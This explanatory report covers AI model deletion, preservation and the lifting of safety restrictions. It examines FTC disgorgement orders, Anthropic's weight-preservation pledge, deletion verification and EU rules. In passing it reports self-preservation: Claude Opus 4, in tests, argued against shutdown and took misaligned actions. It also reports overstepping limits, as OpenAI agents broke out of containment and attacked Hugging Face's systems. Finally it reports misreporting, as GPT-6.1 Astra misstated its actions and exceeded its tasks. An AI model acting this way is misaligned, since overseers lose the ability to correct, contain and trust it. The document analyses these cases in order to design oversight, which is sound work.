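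The deletion also weakened the model in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before the fine-tuning. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, biology and health made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. The vaccine laboratory using the full version would avoid most of this loss, but a biology student using the public version would not.

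### Guarding the module

When the virology module is off, no prompt can extract its contents, because the model doesn't use the module in its calculations. Users can still paste virology information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does. Otherwise, the protection depends on who has the module.

A module is small enough to steal easily. In the 800-million-parameter model, each one has 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. It works only with the core it was trained with, so a thief who wants a closed model's virology capability has to take both. The developer can make this harder by keeping the module on separate servers and loading it only for approved customers, perhaps with more than one employee's consent. If the developer stores the module and core together, a thief may be able to take both in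 one break-in.

The worked example can show what separate storage is worth. Controlling the capability and deciding later was worth 8 without theft, and the risk of theft took away 4.5. Let k be the share of thefts in which the thief also gets the module, and r the share of the harm that a missing module prevents. With everything else unchanged, the value is

8 − 4.5 × [1 − r(1 − k)].

If the thief always gets both files, k is 1 and the value is 3.5, as before. If the thief gets the module one time in five and not having it prevents half the harm, the value rises to 5.3. If the thief can cheaply retrain the core, r is close to zero and storing the files separately adds almost nothing.

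A developer could also publish the core and keep the module for its own approved customers. A single leaked copy of the module would then restore virology for anyone who downloaded it, because the core is already public. An attacker's reversal requirement is therefore the effort of obtaining the module or of retraining the core without it, whichever is less. Making the core harder to retrain doesn't help once the module has leaked.

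Destroying every copy of the module makes the removal permanent. Anyone who wanted to restore the capability would have to train the core on virology, much as they would with a filtered model. A module lets the developer wait for the results of its virology tests before deciding, whereas filtering requires a decision before training starts. While waiting, the developer can take the module offline and keep the rest of the model in service.

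The developer first has to find every copy of the module, including those in checkpoints saved during training and in backups of the full model. If the vaccine laboratory has been running the full model on its own computers, the developer also has to rely on the laboratory to delete its copy.

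## Should a dangerous or retired model be deleted or kept?

A developer that destroys a virology module still has a useful model. If the whole model is dangerous, or a better one has replaced it, the developer has to decide what to do with all of its weights. Companies use "retiring" and "shutting down" for several different decisions, most of which leave the weights intact.

### What "shutting down" can mean

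| Act | What the company still has | What it needs to use the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | A working model for its own staff | A restart of the public service |
| Ending internal use | Weights on its servers | A decision to run them |
| Storing the weights offline | Weights on disconnected drives | Physical access to the drives, and servers to run the model |
| Destroying every copy | Training data and records, if it kept them | A new training run |

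A thief who breaks into the company's network can still take the weights after either of the first two acts. Storing the weights offline makes theft much harder, and destroying them prevents it unless somebody already has a copy.

Announcements about old models usually concern only public access. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that when Anthropic retires a model, the public normally loses access but the company keeps the weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and that others can request access through the API.

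In September 2026, after one of its agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI partly stopped internal use of its most capable models, a step it could reverse at any time. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other running of these models wherever they had access to tools.

### Deletion as a legal remedy

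The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models because of how the companies had collected data, not because of what the models could do.

The first of three well-known cases involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had taken millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them.

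In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The settlement included a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the FTC announced a proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

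| Company | What it had to destroy | What it had to give the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos from closed accounts, facial data made without consent, and any model developed with users' facial data | Statements sworn under penalty of perjury, within 30 days for the photos and 90 days for the rest |
| WW and Kurbo | Children's data collected without parental consent, and any algorithm derived from it | A written statement confirming destruction of the data and describing how it had notified parents |
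| Rite Aid | Images from its face recognition system, and any algorithm developed with them | A yearly certificate from its chief executive on compliance with the order |

The details of the WW statement come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Rite Aid's order combined permanent deletion with a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The company also had to tell third parties to delete their copies.

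Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who wrote that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they develop with it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that if a company only has to delete the data after training the model, it keeps most of what it gained, so breaking the law can be cheaper than buying a licence.

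Let c be the cost of getting the data lawfully, q the chance that the regulator catches a company that doesn't, p the fine, and v the value of the model. A company that cares only about money will break the law if

q(p + v) < c,

where v counts only if the company must destroy the model. With invented figures of $10 million for a licence and a one in five chance of getting caught, a fine of $1.5 million has an expected cost of just $300,000. If the company would also lose a model worth $60 million, the expected cost is $12.3 million, and the licence is the better deal. Deletion matters even more where the FTC cannot fine a first offender at all. That was the position in a 2026 case against the dating site OkCupid, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

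This argument is useful for deterring data theft, but it gives regulators little help with dangerous capabilities. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Everalbum covers models developed "in whole or in part" with users' facial data, even if the models are harmless. Such an order would not cover a dangerous virology model trained on lawfully obtained papers.

The same wording could also be very harsh on a large general model, because the developer might have to destroy the whole model even if only a small share of its training data were unlawful. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) discusses ways to remove the effects of the data without deleting the model. Structural methods arrange the training so that the developer can remove those effects later, for example by detaching a module. Empirical methods remove them approximately, and someone then has to measure how well this worked.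 Fine-tuning easily undoes most unlearning, so a regulator has reason to be sceptical of empirical methods.

### What compliance has looked like

There is little public evidence that companies obeyed these orders. The FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report after a privacy group asked for it, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, according to Biometric Update.

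In its report a year later, Paravision reproduced the order's deletion terms and responded with one sentence, saying it had submitted its written statements on time. The report does not list the models the company destroyed or explain how it searched for copies. This is roughly what the order required, since it called for a sworn statement but no technical proof. The FTC could still demand further records and interview willing staff.

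Paravision also wrote that its face recognition still ranked among the best in the world, and that it had trained the technology it was selling on other images. If so, the order took away a model but left the company able to build another. That may be a fair penalty for misusing photos, but it would not have removed a dangerous capability.

The FTC may now be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. In 2014, OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its owner required neither payment nor deletion, Law360 reports. Commissioner Mark Meador said at the time that all options remained open but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

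Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. PetaPixel specifies that Clarifai certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC and told Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the models. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai confirmed the deletions about twelve years after it received the photos, and copies could have spread in that time.

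### The risk from a stored model

If a company keeps a dangerous model, someone may steal it. The company may also bring the model back under pressure from customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The risk of theft builds up over time. Suppose the developer discovers that its virology model is dangerous and moves every copy into offline storage, where thieves have a 2% chance of success each year. Over ten years, the chance of theft is

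1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

In the worked example, a stolen copy had a 0.5 chance of causing 300 units of harm, and the expected harm from ten years of storage would be about 27 units, which would be a lot to risk for an archive.

The expected harm from keeping a model is much lower if open-weight models soon catch up with it. With the nine-month lag used earlier, the chance of a theft early enough to matter is about 1.5%, and the expected harm falls to a little over 2 units. Claude Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so a thief would gain very little from it today.

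Deleting old, unexceptional models therefore does little for safety. The difficult case is a model with a dangerous ability that nobody else's model has.

### Why investigators and users want it kept

After an accident, a company needs to find out why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the first account described a single system straying from its task. Reports published in late August instead described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joining the attack.

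If OpenAI had destroyed everything on the day it learned of the attack, investigators might never have corrected that first account. Much of the evidence was in the agents' messages, which a company can keep without keeping the model. But investigators have to run the model to find out whether it would do the same thing again or whether a proposed repair works.

Even the Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in pending litigation, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the legal duty ended, the company had 30 days to confirm that it had destroyed the material. Rules made specifically for AI are less complete. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained what a company must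 preserve afterwards.

Researchers have longer-term reasons to keep old models. If someone discovers in 2028 that a popular safety test was flawed, researchers will want to retest the models that passed. They may also want to compare old and new models to see whether a worrying behaviour is growing.

Users' attachment is a much weaker reason to store weights. The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the final withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model that doctors had linked to psychotic episodes. Those users wanted to keep talking to it, and stored weights would help them only if the company later restored the service. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number it offers. Storing the weights is far cheaper, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

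### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes this as a way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Two of Anthropic's reasons for keeping retired models are the needs of users and researchers. A third is that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical option, it took actions that Anthropic calls misaligned. Anthropic is trying to train models to respond better, and it also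 thinks that making retirement less final could reduce the risk. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks these reasons add up to a considerable case, though he rejects the one about bad behaviour. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI system into doing something dangerous, they should never have built and deployed that system. He mentions that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more enthusiastic about the promise but stressed that Anthropic needed to do more.

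Häggström's principle is sound where a company gives up a real safeguard to placate a model. But keeping an old, harmless file gives up almost nothing, so even a small improvement in behaviour could justify it. Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment on whether keeping the weights improves behaviour, though the company could easily run one by repeating the scenarios and telling the model in half of them that its weights would be safe.

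Häggström's main objection is that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless if a deployed model turned out to have an unexpected and extreme ability, such as designing biological weapons. An outsider might steal the weights, or the model or a related one might copy them elsewhere. He argues that such a discovery is plausible because tests before release miss things and a capable model might deliberately hide what it can do. He thinks the company should then be able to destroy the model quickly, and suggests putting petrol in the data centres' sprinklers. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation, and that it should not have made the promise if the situation is likely enough.

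He is right that the promise needs an exception. The published version has none for a model that proves too dangerous to store or for a court order to delete one. Anthropic can still destroy a model that fails its tests before release, as long as the model hasn't already had significant internal use. Anthropic could add a narrow exception for severe danger and keep the rest of the promise, because most retired models will never be nearly that dangerous.

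A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed a compromise in which the company would move the dangerous model to an offline, high-security site where safety researchers could study it, and would set a date for permanent deletion. Researchers could then work while the evidence was most useful. But the company would also be storing the model during the months when a thief would gain most from it, so the site would have to be secure from the first day. A deletion date is most useful for an ability that other developers are unlikely to reproduce, because deletion would come too late if they all had it within a year.

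Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings when the FTC announced its order, and an AI developer in bankruptcy would have creditors who saw its weights as property to sell. The Everalbum order explicitly binds successors, while Anthropic's promise mentions only Anthropic. A developer that wants its models preserved or destroyed should decide in advance what happens to them if the company fails.

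### Might the model have a stake in it?

Anthropic interviews models before it retires them and records any preferences they express. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who would miss it. Anthropic did both, although it does not promise to act on such requests. Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months.

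These interviews are poor evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic concedes that the answers can depend on the context and on whether the model believes the interview is genuine. Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing about endings and farewells, so one would expect them to produce graceful statements about retirement whether or not those statements reflect any experience.

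The Decoder rejects the whole approach. It argues that vulnerable people already tend to believe that chatbots are conscious, and that a company encourages this belief when it writes about its models' well-being or gives one a newsletter. In its view, Anthropic is risking people's mental health for publicity. Häggström, by contrast, thinks some precaution is justified because it is uncertain whether AI systems can be conscious, a question he does not try to settle.

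The Decoder's criticism is stronger against the newsletter than against the archive. Few users will grow more attached to a chatbot because its developer has stored a copy. Anthropic could still take the precaution of keeping the weights for research without saying anything in public about the model's feelings.

It is also unclear how much storage would benefit a model that did have interests. A stored model isn't running, so keeping it only preserves the possibility of running it again. If deletion harms the model, it does so by ending that possibility. A stored model could also be stolen, and the thief could run it and treat it however they liked. Given this uncertainty, the welfare argument is a fair reason to spend a little money on storing a harmless model, but it is much too weak to justify keeping one that could help someone start a pandemic.

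### What OpenAI kept of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

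Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Neither Engadget nor Digital Trends mentions what happened to the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra itself. OpenAI would need them for parts of its investigation, such as testing whether a change to the training had fixed the fault.

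Keeping the base model makes sense if later training caused the deception, because OpenAI can train it again in a different way. If the base model contributed to the deception, new models trained from it may have the same problem.

The virology model would be different because it learned virology in pre-training. A developer that destroyed the finished model but kept the base model would still have nearly all the dangerous knowledge. Anyone who orders or promises a deletion therefore has to specify which earlier checkpoints it covers. They should also specify which later models it covers, since the developer may have trained a successor on the dangerous model's answers.

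### Proving that no copy remains

Suppose the virology developer decides to destroy everything and wants to convince an outsider that it has done so. It can start with a hash, a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If the developer recorded the model's hash when training finished, an inspector can later confirm that a file on a drive is that model.

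The hash is no evidence that the model is gone, because it would be equally valid whether no copies remained or a thousand. It is also little use for finding copies, since changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. An employee who saved the model at lower precision would have a file that works almost as well but whose hash isn't on the inspector's list.

It is more useful for the developer to keep an inventory of every copy, including checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned versions and copies on rented servers, recording each one when it is made and again when it is destroyed. An outsider can compare the inventory with storage bills and network logs to look for unrecorded copies. The record needs to begin during training, because staff who reconstruct it years later will forget things.

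Even with a very good inventory of a model's copies, a developer may still be far from certain that it has deleted them all. If there were 200 copies and the developer had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that it destroyed them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising the chance for each copy to 99.9% would increase this to about 82%, and so would making only 20 copies instead of 200.

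In witnessed destruction, an inspector checks the hash of the file on each drive the developer has listed, then watches someone shred the drive. This is good evidence that the drive held the model and no longer does, but it doesn't show whether the developer has copies on drives it didn't list.

Secure hardware could make deletion easier to verify. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key inside a chip designed never to release it, so a copy of the file is useless anywhere else. To delete the model, the developer destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any it has lost track of. The inspector then has to verify that one key and any backups of it were destroyed, rather than hundreds of files.

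This works only if nobody ever had the weights in readable form outside the protected hardware. The chips that train and run the model have to read it, so they must prevent copying too, and the inspector has to trust their manufacturer. A developer that starts encrypting after a year of ordinary use can't rule out that a readable copy remains from that year. The method doesn't help with models the developer has already published. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model before being ordered to delete it.

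When technical evidence can't establish that a company has deleted a model, the FTC relies on penalties for lying. In 2021, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280. That is tiny compared with the value of a leading model, so the threat of a perjury charge probably matters more to the executive who has to sign the statement confirming deletion. But the executive can only swear to what the company knows. Even if the search is careful and the statement is honest, a forgotten backup or a copy stolen before the search could still exist.

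## Who may lift a safety measure, and what would make the promise credible?

An executive's sworn statement that a company has deleted a model is about the past, while a promise to keep a control in place, or to lift it once the danger has gone, is about what the company will do later, perhaps under different managers.

Suppose a developer has suspended its model's capability to find and exploit software flaws after someone got past the earlier controls. Hospitals that attackers might target fear that the developer will lift the suspension too soon, much as OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within a week when customers complained. Security firms that use the capability to find flaws before criminals do fear that a temporary suspension will never end. The Fable 5 suspension could have worried both groups, because nobody had a written standard for imposing or lifting it.

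The developer could easily satisfy either group alone. It could promise the hospitals that it will never restore the capability, or promise the security firms that it will restore it on a fixed date regardless of the test results. A credible scheme has to address both groups' fears, and most of the available mechanisms address one much better than the other.

### Criteria written in advance

Before anything goes wrong, a developer can publish a list of findings that will trigger a suspension and a list of criteria for restoring the service. The security firms can then see what must happen before they regain the capability, and the hospitals can object if the developer restores it without meeting the criteria.

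Restoration criteria are easier to enforce if they include numbers. Suppose the developer has to show that fewer than 1% of attacks get past its new classifier. The criterion could be 299 failed attacks in a row, because if 1% of attacks still succeeded, independently of one another, the chance of that many consecutive failures would be just under 5%.

A developer could cheat by repeating the test until it passes. A classifier that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the developer has to publish the results of every run. The attacks also have to be new, rather than variations on one known jailbreak. The developer should not be free to narrow the definition of a successful attack afterwards, which Han and Boyle also want to rule out.

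Written criteria can still be ambiguous, and a company that sets its own criteria can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see such a change but can't prevent it.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review date is weaker, because the measure continues until somebody decides to end it. Both are meant to stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, and governments have a mixed record with them.

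In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Congress also set an end date of 2005 for sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The UK Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

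Three famous cases are too few to show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that it depends on who wants the measure kept. The weapons ban had powerful opponents, while the surveillance powers had agencies that used them and argued for keeping them. The developer and its customers would oppose the suspension of an AI capability, so an expiry date might work better on a suspension than on a surveillance power.

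The ease of renewal matters at least as much as the length of the term. If a restriction lasts d days and has a chance s of renewal each time it runs out, its average life is

d / (1 − s).

A needless 90-day suspension with a 90% chance of renewal each time it expires would last 900 days on average. If requiring the regulator to produce fresh evidence for each renewal cut that chance to 50%, the average would fall to 180 days.

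An expiry date on the suspension would not protect the hospitals, because a developer could wait for it to lapse without repairing anything. One solution is to have the regulator's sole authority over the suspension expire instead. If the regulator hasn't justified the suspension within, say, 30 days, the decision passes to a wider group, and the capability stays off until that group votes.

### The right to restrict and the right to restore

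Han and Boyle propose that different parties hold the rights to restrict a service and to restore it. Someone with prior authorisation could immediately impose a restriction limited to a specified risk, and others would review it afterwards. Restoring the service would require new evidence and independent approval. They offer this as a default for debate, arguing that stopping needs less evidence than restarting.

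The earlier worked example gives only partial support to that claim. Running a capability for one period was worth 10 units if it was safe and −20 if it was dangerous. If π is the chance that it is dangerous, running it is worth

10 − 30π,

which is negative once π is above one third. That threshold is the same for stopping a service and for restarting one.

The decisions to suspend a service and to restore it differ mainly in how much time is available. An official who hears of a new attack on a Friday afternoon may have to act on a rough guess, and if the guess is wrong, users lose a few days of service. Restarting is less urgent, and the developer can spend those days testing, so it is reasonable to expect better evidence before the service returns.

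Separating the rights protects the hospitals from a developer that wants its revenue back, but it could leave the security firms worse off. A regulator that can stop a service on weak evidence and loses nothing while the service is off has little reason to hurry, so the later review needs a deadline.

### The revocability record

Han and Boyle also suggest a document called a revocability record, which sets out what has to stay true for a control to keep working. The table applies their six headings to the classifier that suspends the cyber capability.

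| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | A classifier that blocks requests to find or exploit software flaws |
| Effects it blocks | Working attack code reaching a user |
| Adaptations it assumes | Users reword requests or spread them over several accounts |
| Evidence | Dated results from outside testers, including failed runs |
| Service it must preserve | Ordinary programming and debugging |
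| Events that trigger a recheck | A new model version, a new tool or a new route to the model |

Staff would consult this record before they change the system, whereas an audit log records what has already happened. Anyone proposing an update would have to state which claims about control it preserves, which it replaces and which it leaves without good evidence. Suppose a product team wants several copies of the model to share a programming job. The classifier might then miss an attack split among the copies, so the team would have to retest the classifier or add another control before releasing the update.

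An update can in effect lift a safety measure early by making it ineffective. A vote would not catch this, because nobody decides to lift anything. Han and Boyle argue that such updates need an explicit owner, and that permission to speed up a system should not implicitly include permission to weaken the supervisor's control. The risk may fall on people other than those who benefit from the speed.

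The record can also help security firms because it lists the service that a restriction has to preserve. If the classifier starts to block ordinary debugging, the firms can point to that entry. However, the record soon becomes misleading if staff neglect it. Han and Boyle, whose proposal is still untested, add that a supervisor can't rely on the restricted agents' own reports about who holds authority.

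### Several keys for one lock

A developer can make early lifting harder by requiring several people to approve it. Cryptography can enforce such a rule for an encrypted file. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, software hides the key K in the equation of a straight line,

f(x) = K + ax,

where a is a random number. One holder receives f(1), another f(2) and a third f(3). Any two of them can work out the line and so recover the key. For example, the holders of f(1) and f(2) calculate 2f(1) − f(2), which equals K. One value alone fits every possible key. (Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.)

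Requiring a second key-holder's consent constrains the developer only if it can't restore the capability alone. If the developer has built the cyber capability as a detachable module and kept only an encrypted copy, it needs the second key-holder to restore it. A classifier doesn't create this dependence, because a developer with the full model on its servers can run another copy without the classifier, whoever holds the keys. Unlocking a module creates the same problem, because the developer could save a readable copy while the module is in use.

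Key-holders can also ease the fear that a restriction will never end, as long as no single holder has a veto. If any two of three keys are enough to restore the service, it can return even if one holder refuses, loses its key or closes down. Requiring all three would let any one holder block restoration forever.

### Escrow

In escrow, an independent party stores something valuable and hands it over once stated conditions are met. Business customers already use escrow to make sure they can get a software supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit the cyber module with an escrow agent and delete its own copy. The agent would return the module once the auditor confirmed that the developer had met the restoration criteria.

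The arrangement reassures the security firms that the capability still exists, and the hospitals that the developer can't restore it alone. The escrow contract can also specify whether, in a bankruptcy, the agent should return the module, pass it to a successor or destroy it.

However, the hospitals have to believe that the developer deleted its copy, which is very hard to prove. The agent also becomes a target for thieves. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the module from any one store, as in the earlier storage example, the combined annual risk for two independent stores is nearly 4%. A safer version gives the agent one share of an encryption key rather than the module itself, since a thief who steals one share learns nothing useful.

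### Rehearsing the return

A promise to restore a service is more believable if the developer has practised doing it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes a restoration test on documents that a language model wrote. The software saves approved and unapproved versions, writes the chosen one back to disk and checks its hash before any further work begins. It separately records the version somebody chose, the file it restored and the result of later repairs. A developer could rehearse restoring a checkpoint in the same way and publish how long it took.

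The same paper includes a test in which the software checks permission when a failure happens, rather than relying on an earlier approval. Similarly, when the service restarts, Han and Boyle would reject approvals issued before a restriction. For the cyber capability, this would mean vetting customers again instead of loading last month's list, which might include the attacker.

Han and Boyle count a restart as successful only if useful service returns, the remaining risk stays below the agreed ceiling and the next intervention still works. So in a rehearsal, the developer should restore the capability for its own testers, then suspend it again and check that it has stopped.

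Rehearsals mostly cover the technical part of a restart, but that part did not delay Fable 5's return. A realistic exercise would also include the officials who have to approve the restart, and it should cover effects outside the company's servers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the actions of AI agents, recommends planning recovery before deployment and describing an undo by its consequences. For the cyber capability, the plan should include a response to attack code that users have already saved.

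### Logs that show tampering

To hold anyone to these rules, outsiders need an honest record of who changed a control and when. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash calculated from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ).

If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The developer publishes the latest hash regularly, so it can't recalculate the whole chain unnoticed.

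*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a licensing scheme based on this kind of log. A certificate would let an AI system operate while it met the conditions. An authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if its supporting evidence proved wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed their thresholds. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the revocation in the same public log.

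A log partly addresses both fears, because the hospitals can see when someone loosens a control and the security firms can see how long officials have left a request unanswered. But an intact chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries, and it would stay intact if an employee changed a threshold without logging it. The log therefore works best when the software cannot change a control until it has written the entry, and when an outsider periodically compares the entries with the system.

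Customers also need a way to use the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests linking each complaint to an identifier for the disputed action, and stating who will review the complaint, what evidence the company keeps and what remedies are available. A security firm blocked by the classifier could quote a reference number from the refusal without access to the developer's internal systems.

### Outside auditors

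An auditor can check whether the classifier works, the log is complete and the developer has met its criteria. That helps with both fears, provided the auditor is competent and doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Audits usually fail because the auditor depends on the organization being audited. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited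 cut pollution.

Methods for judging an AI model's cyber capability are less settled than those for measuring chimney smoke, so even a well-paid, independent auditor could get it wrong. But the experiment is good evidence that how an auditor is chosen and paid affects the result.

### What EU law provides

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures.

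Article 93 contains no procedure for lifting a restriction, but it lets a provider offer commitments during talks with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer could use this to give restoration criteria legal force, for example by offering to keep the cyber capability suspended until outside testers had completed 299 failed attacks.

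Providers also have a right to a hearing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that applies Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks, to them. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company what remedies it has and normally give it at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. This emergency procedure resembles Han and Boyle's proposal to restrict now and review later.

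The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) made the emergency power more explicit. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market after a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation sets no end date for such a measure and no test for lifting it.

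CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected to this power in the draft. The industry group argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, not against the models inside them, and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. Article 18 seems to provide that right, but the objection about scope is more serious, and a court may have to settle it. CCIA Europe also warned that such measures could be unworkable for open-source models, which is right where people have already downloaded the weights.

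Other product laws do more to address the fear that a restriction will never end. An older EU rule, which remains in British law as *Article 21 Restrictive measures*, requires authorities to withdraw or amend a measure promptly once the company shows that it has taken effective action. The EU's medical device law includes a similar duty, quoted in *Article 99 good administrative practice*, though the device must also meet the law's requirements. Article 18 has no such provision, but EU lawmakers could copy one into the AI Act.

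| Rule | Who can restrict | When the restriction has to end | Chance to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | Not stated | Usually at least 10 working days |
| Urgent measures under the 2026 regulation | Commission | Not stated | Afterwards, if Article 18 applies |
| Older product rule, kept in British law | Product safety authorities | Promptly after effective action | At least 10 days, or afterwards if urgent |
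| Medical device law | National authorities | Immediately after effective correction | Before the measure, or afterwards if urgent |

A developer's rights are more detailed when the Commission wants to fine it. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they cite. Under *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding restriction, but a case can take more than a year, and a model suspended that long may be obsolete by the time the court rules.

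The 2026 regulation is also more specific about tightening controls than about loosening them. After the Commission closes a case that might have led to a fine, it can reopen it if a provider breaks its commitments, if the information was misleading or if the risks have changed significantly. A company that builds products on someone else's model can comment before the Commission closes a case that its complaint started. The regulation has no similar provision for a security firm that wants to argue for the return of a suspended model.

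The regulation handles auditors well. The Commission chooses the experts who evaluate a model on its behalf, and it must consider any shared ownership, shared staff or contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can demand the same access that the provider's employees have, including to the weights.

### State laws and voluntary pledges

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold for training computation.

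The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor every year, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment replaced. An auditor that wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

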